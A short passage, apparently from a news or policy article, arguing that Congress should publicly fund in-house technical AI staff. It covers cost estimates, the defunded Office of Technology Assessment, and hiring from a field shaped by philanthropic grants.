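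Publicly funding technical staff in Congress would do the most to help officials judge AI policy independently. If each expert cost as much as one of the first Horizon fellows, 100 would cost about $19 million, less than the two AI political networks spent on one New York primary. The staff would answer to Congress, and nobody outside it would choose their subjects. Congress used to have its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment, but stopped funding it in 1995.

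Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping their staff, so Congress would need to pay well and offer real careers as well as hire more people. It would also be hiring from a field that Coefficient Giving's grants helped to train. It could offset that by recruiting experts in discrimination, labour and consumer protection alongside people who study catastrophic risk.
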